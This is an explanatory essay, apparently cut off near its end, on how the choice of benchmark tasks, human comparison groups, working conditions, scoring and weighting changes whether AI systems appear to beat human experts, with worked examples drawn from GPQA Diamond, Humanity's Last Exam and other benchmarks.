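# How the choice of benchmark tasks shapes comparisons between AI systems and human experts

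## What is being compared when an AI system is said to match a human expert?

Researchers compare AI systems with human experts by giving both the same kind of task and scoring the results. The tasks range from multiple-choice questions to office projects that would take a person weeks, and the outcome often depends on which tasks the researchers choose.

Two results from the autumn of 2026 show how widely verdicts on one system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can differ. Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Experts with PhDs whom OpenAI had recruited in 2024 to answer the same questions scored just under 70%, according to Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. In October, the research group Epoch AI tried Astra on samples of its own staff's work, such as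 designing a graphic or planning a research project. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Astra's output met 65% of the criteria they would apply to an employee, and that they would have rejected or revised its work on every task if a person had submitted it.

Both statements are true. The GPQA result measures how well Astra answers short questions that have a known correct answer, and the Epoch result measures how well it produces finished work for an employer. A system can be far ahead of skilled people at one of these tasks and behind them at the other, so the results would conflict only if both measured a single overall ability.

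### Some vocabulary

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. OpenAI's o1 is no longer a frontier model, but it was one in September 2024, when it became the first model to outscore the PhD experts on GPQA Diamond, with 78%.

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the AI system. Most benchmarks lack one. In the coding tables of *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of benchmarks for language models, 146 entries have a human baseline and 305 do not. For those 305, any claim that a model is "at human level" has to take its human comparison from another source.

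Graders usually score work with no single right answer by using a rubric or calculating a win rate. A rubric is a list of separate criteria for marking a piece of work; Epoch's 65% is a share of rubric items. A win rate is the share of blind side-by-side comparisons in which graders prefer the model's work to the person's, and it can change a good deal depending on how ties are counted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that graders prefer the model's work in 40 pairs out of 100, prefer the person's in 45, and cannot choose in 15. The model's win rate is 40% if ties count for neither side and 55% if they count for the model. Published figures often count ties for the model. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which covers tests on real freelance projects, counts a project as automated when the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.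 By that rule, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8% of projects.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines this as the top models' scores being statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. That ceiling can be below 100% because answer keys contain mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older and widely used exam-style benchmark, have errors in the official answers. GPQA Diamond now also looks close to saturated. The six models in OpenAI's release table all score between 92.6% and 96.0% on it, and Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, lists it among "legacy evaluations" on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

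Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. This is hardly a problem for a ruler, which measures length directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that AI benchmarks measure abstract things such as "mathematical ability" indirectly, and that no agreed metric exists to check them against. It cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half had either a contested definition of the ability in question or no definition, and a little under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

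### Five choices behind every comparison

Anyone comparing an AI system with human experts has to choose the tasks, the people, the working conditions, the scoring method, and how much each task counts toward the average. Any of these choices can change the result, sometimes by more than a new generation of models would.

A comparison depends first on which tasks the benchmark includes. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks often contain only work that is easy to grade, which tends to favour the models, since in the researchers' own tests the models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. Some benchmark builders instead lower scores through adversarial filtering, keeping only the candidate tasks that some existing model got wrong. Epoch similarly lowered scores by dropping a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That was sensible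 for a group interested in what remains to be automated, but it means that a finding that the models failed every task partly reflects which tasks were left.

The comparison also depends on who counts as an expert, and even a narrow definition leaves room for variation. According to Margondai and colleagues, the domain experts who took GPQA when it was created in 2023 scored 65%, or 74% after discounting errors the experts themselves identified. In medicine, the choice of doctor may matter more. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reported that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Comparing it with specialists in the relevant diseases would quite possibly give a different result.

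Sometimes an AI system is compared with an existing solution rather than a person doing the task. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* describes a test in which Anthropic's model beat the expert on 86 of 100 scientific programming tasks. The "expert" was a reference solution attached to each task. The model had up to 12 hours to improve an existing program and development data to test it on, but whoever wrote the reference solution had no similar chance to revise it.

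Working conditions include time, tools, help and the number of attempts. In an earlier diagnostic study by Microsoft-affiliated researchers, which Margondai and colleagues discuss, a system of several cooperating models scored 80% to 85.5% accuracy on 304 published case conferences, against an average of 20% for 21 physicians. Those physicians were generalists, and the researchers barred them from using search engines or consulting colleagues, as doctors ordinarily would with a baffling case. The 20% figure measures how doctors perform alone and from memory, so it is a poor estimate of what they achieve in a hospital.

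The time allowed for a task can reverse the result. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, the best AI agents of the time scored about four times as high as human experts when each side had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Reporting either result alone would have hidden this reversal. Those agents are old by now, and the amount of time humans need to overtake AI agents has probably changed.

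The number of attempts allowed matters in the same way. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports how a specially trained version of o1 performed at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Under the same rules as the human contestants, with ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, far more than a human contestant could have used, the same model scored 362.14, above the threshold for a gold medal.

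Published reports often leave such conditions out. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 have a human baseline, but only one of those 49 states the time limit people worked under. A reader of the other 48 cannot tell whether the human score came from careful work or a quick glance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, what resources they had, and any differences between the human and AI tests.

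The fourth choice is how to score the work. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports results on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of multi-week office projects built from thousands of scattered emails, chat threads and data files. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric pass rate of any model at the time, but it met all the criteria on only 3% of the tasks. The right measure depends on what happens to the work next. Partial credit is informative if a colleague will check and repair the work. But a report that goes straight to a client may be worth nothing if it meets only nine out of ten criteria, so the 3% figure is closer to what the client cares about.

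Anyone who reports a single score has decided how much each kind of task counts, even if they take a plain average. People disagree about how to set these weights. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to select domains by their share of economic output. Their benchmark covers fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government and real estate. That is a defensible way to track frontier models, but it would be a strange way to estimate how much of a country's work AI can do.

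Even the ranking of two frontier models depends on which tests an index combines. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall capabilities index but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software-engineering version. On Artificial Analysis's overall index, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 65.7 to 61.2, according to OpenAI's own table.

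### How the lead can change hands

A little algebra makes the mechanism plain. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) writes a system's performance as its expected score over a distribution of tasks, so that each task counts in proportion to its probability. With a finite number of task types this is a weighted average. Let $m_i$ be the model's score on task type $i$, $h_i$ the human score, and $w_i$ the weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Subtracting the human average from the model average gives

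$$\text{gap} = \sum_i w_i\,(m_i - h_i).$$

A positive gap means the model leads. The choice of people affects $h_i$, working conditions and scoring can affect both $m_i$ and $h_i$, and the choice of tasks determines which terms are in the sum.

Here is an example. All the numbers are invented.

| Type of task | Model | Expert | Difference | Weight, exam-heavy mix | Weight, project-heavy mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
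| Exam questions | 0.95 | 0.80 | +0.15 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Work deliverables | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Open-ended projects | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

With the exam-heavy weights, the gap is 0.120 − 0.015 − 0.020 = 0.085, so the model leads by 8.5 percentage points. With the project-heavy weights and the same scores, the gap is 0.03 − 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.17, so the model trails by 17 percentage points.

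A researcher who collects 80 exam questions, 15 deliverables and 5 projects, then averages over all 100 items, gives the exam questions 80% of the weight, and may do so without intending to. Exam questions are cheap to collect and quick to mark, so a benchmark built on a small budget will tend to give them more weight.

Changing only the weights can move the gap in this example anywhere from +15 points (all exams) to −40 (all open-ended projects). If deliverables and projects share the remaining weight equally, the model leads only when exam questions make up more than 62.5% of the total. If it were ahead on all three types, it would lead under any weighting. Because the lead can depend on the weights, there is good reason to publish results by task type, although a model that leads on every broad type may still trail on a narrower one.

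The other choices can also change the sign of the gap. If the exam-heavy weights stay the same but the expert can use reference books in the exam, the expert's exam score might rise from 0.80 to 0.92. The gap would then be 0.024 − 0.015 − 0.020 = −0.011, which puts the model slightly behind.

The formula assumes that the scores share a scale, which is often doubtful. A score of 0.60 might mean that 60% of the answers were right, or that the work met 60% of the rubric items but nobody could use it. It is hard to say what the average of two such scores measures.

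### Three claims that are easy to run together

If a model scores higher than the experts, the narrowest conclusion is that it did better on these items under these conditions. Even this conclusion needs statistical support, since a small difference on a few hundred questions may be noise. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 26-point difference on GPQA Diamond is very unlikely to be noise, so it holds for those questions and those experts.

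The further claim that the model is better at this kind of work requires the items to represent the work and the score to predict performance outside the test. The same review found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, the use of tasks that are easy to obtain. Benchmarks modelled on paid work should meet these requirements better, but *One Capability or Many?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether they measure anything distinct from general test-taking. The study analyses twelve benchmarks as if they were items on a psychological test taken by frontier models. It applies two standard checks, one on the structure of the scores and one on what they predict, and the two give conflicting results for the same benchmarks.

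When OpenAI announced in 2024 that o1 had outperformed the PhD experts, it added that the result did not make o1 "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only more proficient at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. Headlines about "PhD-level" AI tend to omit this qualification.

The claim that the model is more intelligent than the expert goes further still, because it covers tasks of every kind, including those not in any benchmark, and requires a definition of intelligence. Defining intelligence means making the earlier choices again. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches most human experts at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer", and acknowledges that this leaves out dealing with the physical world and with other people, as well as most actual jobs. After trying Claude Fable 5.2 on a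 range of hard projects, Mollick judged that it "almost" met this definition. Someone whose definition included the excluded work would have to judge the same model on different tasks.

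## How do tasks get into a benchmark, and how does each filter move the result?

Mollick's definition of artificial general intelligence covers only what people do at a computer. Most benchmarks have the same limit because a researcher can only give a language model tasks that fit into a prompt or a folder of files. Designers then drop more tasks, for example because they cost too much to grade or because the models already do them well. Each of these filters can change the scores of models and people, sometimes in opposite directions.

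### Which side each filter favours

Restricting a benchmark to on-screen tasks that fit into text favours the models. It removes work that depends on being in a room with someone, such as examining a patient, and usually removes the background knowledge an employee has built up over months. Some designers relax this restriction a little by adding pictures. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions, about 14% of which require understanding an image as well as text.

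Tasks also have to be quick to grade. A program can mark a multiple-choice answer instantly, while an expert might need an hour to mark a report. Phan and colleagues banned open-ended questions for this reason. About 24% of their questions are multiple-choice, and the rest have a short answer that a grader can check against a key. This filter also favours the models, as Epoch AI's researchers noted, because developers can train them on whatever a program can mark. *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) compares such training to cramming.

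A test with an answer key also needs experts to agree on the answers. That rules out questions on which two competent lawyers would give different advice, although handling such questions is a large part of what clients pay lawyers for. In that respect the filter favours the models. But designers often check agreement by having experts answer the questions, and dropping the ones they get wrong raises the experts' expected score, so the net effect could favour either the models or the experts.

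Adversarial filtering favours people because it removes tasks that models can already do. It can also affect how the remaining questions are written. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop that accepted a mathematics question if at most three of five models solved it. Many contributors kept revising their questions after seeing the models' replies, even when the questions had already passed.

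Requiring that people can solve a task favours people, because it removes tasks they would fail. Designers usually add the requirement to catch bad questions, since a question that no expert can answer may be ambiguous or wrong.

Finally, designers retire tests that nearly every leading model has solved. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its overall index in September, and the testing company Vals AI no longer runs it on new models (Vals AI, *GPQA Diamond*). This is sensible, but a test on which models clearly beat experts then stops counting toward the average. An index refreshed this way can stay well below 100% for years while the models improve, and anyone who reads the gap as the remaining distance to human ability will underestimate the models.

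### How designers usually choose tasks

*Measuring what Matters*, by Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. It found that 81.3% use exact matching against an answer key for at least part of the score, and 40.7% use it for the whole score. Only 13.0% use any human ratings, and fewer than 10% use complete real-world tasks.

The reviewers also recorded how designers sampled their tasks. The textbook method is to define the full range of tasks and draw from it at random, so that the score estimates how often the model would succeed across that range. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks use this method even in part, and 7.0% use it entirely. The most common method is targeted sampling, in which designers map out a range of tasks and deliberately pick from it, and 55.2% use it at least partly. Criterion sampling, which 46.2% use at least partly, means keeping whatever meets a stated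 rule, as in adversarial filtering. Convenience sampling is the only method used in 12.3% of the benchmarks.

A designer who reuses existing tasks also inherits the filters used to select them. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. It bans calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable by hand, and a model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers. Other designers start from the work itself, as in GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks sampled by occupation.

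On the two-thirds of benchmarks that lack a human baseline, a low model score could mean that the model is worse than people or that people would fail the tasks too.

These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who independently coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also covers conference papers only up to 2024, so it misses most of the recent benchmarks built from professional work.

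### How filtering can separate equals

An invented example shows how large the effect of filtering can be. Suppose a model and an expert each succeed with probability 0.95 on half of a large pool of tasks and 0.65 on the other half, so both average 0.80. Tasks that are hard for the model are no more likely than others to be hard for the expert.

A designer gives the model one attempt at every task and keeps the ones it fails. That keeps 5% of the tasks that are easy for the model and 35% of those that are hard for it, so hard tasks now make up 0.35 / (0.05 + 0.35) = 87.5% of the benchmark. If the model tries the remaining tasks again, its expected score is

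$$0.125 \times 0.95 + 0.875 \times 0.65 = 0.6875.$$

The expert still scores 0.80, because the model's failures carry no information about which tasks the expert finds hard.

Now the designer gives each remaining task to four experts with the same strengths and weaknesses, and keeps it if at least three of them succeed. If each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$p^4 + 4p^3(1-p),$$

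which is about 0.986 for the tasks that are easy for experts and 0.563 for the hard ones. Easy tasks therefore rise from half of the benchmark to 0.986 / (0.986 + 0.563), or about 64%. A further expert of the same kind would score about 0.84.

| Tasks kept | Model's retest score | Expert's retest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Model failed once | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Model failed once, and at least 3 of 4 experts succeeded | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.15 |

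Filtering has therefore produced a 15-point gap between a model and experts of equal ability. The gap would look bigger if the designer skipped the retest and reported the answers used for filtering. On the remaining tasks, the four experts' original answers would average about 0.91, since some tasks passed the filter because of a lucky answer, and the model's would average zero.

The example assumes that models and experts struggle with different tasks. If the same tasks were hard for both, keeping only the tasks the model failed would lower the expert's score to 0.69 too. The check by four experts would then raise both scores to about 0.71, leaving no gap. The filter would also have no effect if every task were equally hard for the model, because its failures would then be random. A different model, with different weaknesses, would lose less than the one the designer used as a filter. How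 much adversarial filtering distorts a real comparison therefore depends largely on how much the tasks that people find hard overlap with those that models find hard.

### GPQA: selecting on people's answers

The full GPQA set has 448 four-option questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts wrote them to be hard to look up. Skilled people from other fields spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, with unrestricted web access, and scored 34%, against 25% for guessing. GPQA Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

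That rule selects questions by how people answered them, and it favours experts. Even so, the PhDs whom OpenAI recruited in 2024 scored just under 70% on questions that two earlier experts had both got right. They worked under different conditions, but some drop is to be expected when new experts answer questions chosen partly because earlier experts got them right. Because the rule favours experts, the models' lead over them is more convincing than the same lead on an unfiltered set would be.

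GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out. The best models now score close to what a scientist who answered every question correctly would get. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), expert validators marked seven of the 198 questions as unreliable because they disagreed with the question writers. If all seven of those answers in the key are wrong, the scientist would score about 96.5%, and GPT-6 Astra already scores 96.0%.

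In a statistical audit of 165 Diamond questions, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six on which stronger models converge on an option other than the official answer. This is weaker evidence, because the question writers designed the wrong options to be tempting and the models may be choosing them for that reason.

### Humanity's Last Exam: selecting on models' failures

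For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues collected questions from nearly 1,000 specialists and offered $500,000 in prizes. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. Before submitting a question, contributors had to test it on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A question went forward only if the models could not solve it or, for multiple-choice questions, if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this filter, and two rounds of expert review reduced these to 2,500.

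At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues say such low scores are "partially by design". But Grok 2, which was not used to filter the questions, also scored only 3.0%, so the questions were not just hard for the models used to filter them.

The models would surely have scored far higher on all the submitted questions than the 2.7% recorded at launch, because in roughly four out of five attempts they did well enough to block the question. This doesn't mean that they could answer 80% of what specialists asked, since many of those attempts were probably reworkings of an earlier question and the models had several chances between them.

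Phan and colleagues wrote that the low scores show a significant gap between models and the "expert human frontier". That frontier is the combined knowledge of all the contributors, each writing about their own field. It is a reasonable standard for academic knowledge, but no single expert would come close to it across more than a hundred subjects.

#### Wrong answers survive the filter

Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and that the models are marked wrong on all 5 and on 19 of the other 95. Then 5 of the 24 remaining questions have wrong official answers, and the error rate has risen from 5% to 21%. Reviewers have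 to find those errors among questions hard enough that every model failed them.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam with the help of outside experts. It accepted 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation attached to the answer, which does not affect scores. Where the experts corrected the question or the answer, the models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14.4% to 52.5% on those items. Across the whole exam, the corrections raised scores by about 7 to 10 points.

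These results call for some caution because the auditors work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, and used leading models to help find errors and propose repairs. That could have shifted the new key toward answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions. Even if the true effect is only half as large, a good part of the apparent model failure on these items came from errors in the answer key.

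#### The case for filtering on failure

Scores on the exam have climbed quickly. In January 2026, when *Nature* published the exam as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the leading model scored 38.3%, according to Riemer and Peter. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists 55.5% for Claude Fable 5. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's figure comes from a different set-up, so the gap between the last two scores is not due only to the models.

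This climb is the best argument for adversarial filtering. When Phan and colleagues built the exam, leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, so another test of that difficulty would have measured almost none of the next two years' progress. Scores on the exam started near zero, which left room to measure it. A filter that lowers every model's score does little harm to comparisons between models, provided that it doesn't lower some models' scores more than others.

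The same score causes problems when people read it as a comparison with humans. Riemer and Peter object to treating the exam as a path to general intelligence, partly because it measures performance on one kind of question. They point out that mathematics makes up 41% of it, so it is of little use to someone choosing a model for customer service. The calculation above gives another reason to doubt the comparison. The questions were included because models failed them, and nobody selected a matching set that specialists had failed. Publishing the models' results on all the candidate questions alongside the final scores would have helped.

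### Humanity's First Exam: selecting for easy tasks that trip models

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google looked for tasks that ordinary people find easy and on which a model's failure looks absurd, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They gave each task to five models, four times each, and kept it only if there was at least one mistake in the 20 tries. This is a much gentler filter than the one for Humanity's Last Exam.

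Each original task, or seed, came with variants that changed surface details such as names or layout but kept the same logic. The variants also had to make some model fail at least once. This produced 315 families of five prompts, which the researchers then cut down:

- Four people tried each seed, and 64 families dropped out because fewer than three of the four solved it. That left 251.
- A quality audit removed another 115 families, for example because of an ambiguous picture or a wrong answer key. That left 136.
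- The researchers dropped one variant from each remaining family, which left 544 prompts.

They then gave each model six attempts at every prompt. The usual measure, pass@1, is the share of tasks a model gets right on a single attempt, and here it is the average over the six. The researchers' stricter measure is the chance that a model gets everything right when it tries each of a family's four prompts four times, or 16 attempts in all. If $c_j$ of the six attempts at prompt $j$ were correct, the family's score is

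$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

This is a harsh measure. If a model makes one mistake in its 24 attempts at a family, its pass@1 for that family is 96%, but its all-attempts score is 5/15, or 33%. The top five models have a pass@1 of 96% to 98% and average 85.8% on the all-attempts measure. GPT-6.2 Astra does best, with a pass@1 of 97.8% and an all-attempts score of 92.4%. Its all-attempts score stays high because its errors cluster on a few prompts that it nearly always gets wrong.

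#### Comparing the models with the human raters

Single human raters got 80.3% of the 315 candidate seeds right and 90.8% of the 136 seeds in the final benchmark. The models' scores of 96% to 98% come from a different test than the 90.8%, so comparing them doesn't show that the models are better than the raters.

The raters did not answer the final seeds again, so the 90.8% comes from the same answers that decided which seeds stayed, and no surviving seed can have a human score below 75%. By the paper's counts, accuracy was already 90.8% on the 251 seeds left after the human check, so the whole rise came from that check rather than the quality audit. In the invented example, the same three-out-of-four rule produced 0.91 on the original answers but 0.84 on a retest. New raters might well score below 90.8% here too, though nobody has measured this.

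The earlier figure of 80.3% avoids this problem, but it covers 179 seeds that the models' reported scores leave out. The models' scores also include the variants, which no human rater tried. The raters made one attempt each, with pen and paper and no calculator. The models had no tools either, but many human mistakes were slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence. There is no human figure for the all-attempts measure, so we can't tell from a model's 92.4% whether the model is more or less consistent than a person.

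For these reasons Kelly and colleagues compare only which kinds of task each side finds hard. People did worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%) and best on visual ones (84%), while the models' accuracy fell from 98% on the first group to 83% on the second. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. Among the final seeds, models did no better on those that all four people solved (89%) than on those that three solved (93%). So the assumption that people and models find different tasks hard seems about right for this benchmark, and may even understate the difference. Filtering on model failure distorts a comparison most under these conditions.

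Of the 18 models in the main results, 16 came out after the researchers had finished collecting tasks, so the researchers could not have filtered tasks against those models directly. Both filters should still have favoured people, yet the best models look at least as accurate on a single attempt as one unaided person. The benchmark is better evidence that models have odd blind spots than that people outperform them on simple tasks.

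### ActiveVision: choosing a skill instead of failures

Designers can look for a weakness without filtering individual tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) started from the theory that some visual tasks require looking back at an image repeatedly, because no short description can hold all the information needed. Their benchmark, ActiveVision, has 17 types of task based on this idea, such as following a tangled rope from one end to the other. A program generated the underlying shapes at random, an image model turned them into realistic pictures, and the researchers took five examples of each type. They don't describe discarding examples that a model had solved.

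Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 items, taking about half a minute per item. The best model without tools, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Models scored much higher when they could write and run their own image-processing code, but the best of these agents, running on Claude Fable 5, got 50.6% and took about 14 minutes per item.

If ActiveVision's items were not filtered one by one, such filtering cannot explain this gap, which makes ActiveVision cleaner evidence of a human advantage than Humanity's First Exam. But its tasks are not a neutral sample of visual work, because the researchers chose types they expected to be hard for a system that takes in an image once. The human baseline is also small, with three participants. The result dates from July 2026, and newer models are better at visual tasks. On the visual families in Humanity's First Exam, the all-attempts score rose from 30.5% for Claude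 Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Fable 5.2. The gap on ActiveVision may have narrowed since, but it probably has not closed.

### When tasks hardened against models defeat people

In all the examples so far, filtering on model failure either favored people in the comparison or was done without measuring people's performance. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a case in which it put people at a disadvantage. Barton works at Mercor, which sells evaluation data to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in how people think about benchmarks. Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants, with an average of five and a half years' experience, to do four month-end closing tasks. Each task involved searching a company's files for the right numbers, doing the calculations and delivering a table of results.

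The accountants averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the models' perfect scores left no room for improvement.

The licensed accountants probably failed most of the tasks because of how the tasks were written, not because they can't do their own work. The tasks were simplified versions of ones from a benchmark that Mercor had built to stump models. The task writers had added realistic requirements that were easy to miss, and these built on one another, so overlooking a single number could lose most of the points. The writers expected a junior accountant to score only about 30% and a mid-level one 55%. One of them said that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results."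 The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no prior knowledge of the company, which made the tasks harder for them, and the tasks didn't test skills such as dealing with clients.

Hidden details were hard for both people and earlier models, so there was little reason to expect that adding them would favour people. The models then improved. According to Barton, the best ones were still below the accountants' average 18 months earlier. The accountants were therefore compared with newer models on tasks made difficult to defeat older ones.

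Checking that people could solve the tasks would have exposed this early, but it would also have removed many of the tasks. Barton argues that it makes sense to go beyond what one person can do, because work that was previously impossible or too expensive may be the most valuable thing AI can offer. That is a fair aim for a benchmark of AI systems, but it makes the accountants' 37% a poor measure of how well accountants do their jobs. The models' advantage in careful searching and following instructions is probably still real.

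## Who are the humans, and under what conditions do they work?

On Mercor's accounting tasks, "human level" means a licensed accountant who is new to the company. On other benchmarks it can mean an anonymous online worker, a PhD student from another field, an olympiad medallist or a panel of specialists. A model can beat some of these people and lose to others on the same test.

### From the average person to the committee

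ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay, average 77%, while a panel of ordinary people scores 98%. Both figures appear in a collection of human scores by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group. The panel got credit for a puzzle if at least two people solved some part of it within two attempts, so the 98% mainly shows that nearly all the puzzles are solvable. A model that scored 85% would beat the average crowd worker but not the panel, even if no panel member could score 85% alone.

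A small calculation shows how much depends on the rule for combining people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five experts each answer 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If the five vote, the majority is right with probability

$$\binom{5}{3}0.7^3\,0.3^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.7^4\,0.3 + 0.7^5 \approx 0.84.$$

If a group of five experts, each right 70% of the time, gets credit whenever at least one member is right, it scores $1 - 0.3^5$, or 99.8%. A model that scores 80% beats each expert but falls slightly below the group's majority vote and far below this pooled score. Real experts tend to miss the same questions, which reduces the group's advantage over a single expert. The pooled score also assumes that someone can pick the right answer out of five, which is realistic for a puzzle whose solution is easy to check but much less so for a medical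 diagnosis.

The human score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is pooled across teams. Forty people, a mix of exceptional undergraduates and specialists, worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access. Together they solved 35% of the problems, but a typical team probably solved considerably fewer.

### Placing people on a scale built for models

The Lab also used its collection to place groups of people on the scale used by Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one measure. The method uses all the available scores to estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so researchers can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The Lab entered each group of people as if it were another model.

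| Group | Estimated capability | Position among the models |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | passed in late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | level with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | above GPT-5, at 2.81 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | far above GPT-5 |

GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, was ahead of the single expert and behind the committee, so whether it had reached "human expert level" depended on which of the two it was compared with. Today's models are considerably stronger and have very likely passed the committee too. The Lab projected that models would reach the top performers by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

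The scale's human data are much weaker than its model data, because most human groups have only two to four scores. The position of the domain experts depends on just two GPQA Diamond scores, which are more than 11 points apart, and an MMLU score that the benchmark's creators estimated without testing anyone. The top performers are two individuals, the top player on a geography benchmark and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medallist's 90% covers all levels of a mathematics benchmark, but the Lab entered it as a score on the hardest level, which probably makes top performers look better than they are. Given these weaknesses, a forecast interval of ten months seems far too narrow.

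PhDs from other fields scored 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, less than guessing would give. This score understates what an educated outsider can do, because the set favours questions that such people got wrong.

The Lab also had to remove 8 of its 38 benchmarks to get a sensible order. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above both the generalists and the experts. This happened because researchers mostly test crowd workers on common-sense tasks, which are easy for people but have been hard for models, and mostly test experts on difficult science. The scale measures difficulty largely by how poorly models perform, so the crowd workers got a lot of credit for tasks that people find easy. When the Lab filled the gaps with guessed scores, most expert groups moved back above the average human.

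Removing the common-sense benchmarks is reasonable if the aim is to rank people by technical skill. But it also removes tasks on which models did badly compared with people, so the dates at which models "passed" each group apply only to technical and scientific questions. The Lab says this, and adds that an expert-level score doesn't mean a model can replace an expert at work.

### When people disagree about the right answer

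One of the Lab's two committee figures, 79.6% on a finance benchmark, is the rate at which experts agreed with one another. The Lab treats it as a score, as if the experts had been wrong on the other 20%, but two experts can disagree on questions of professional opinion without either being wrong.

Disagreement of this kind can also make a model look superhuman. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested people and 13 text-embedding models on the same items from 16 datasets. These models turn passages of text into lists of numbers so that a computer can search or sort the passages by meaning. The best model averaged 80.1 and the people averaged 77.6, which put the people fourth.

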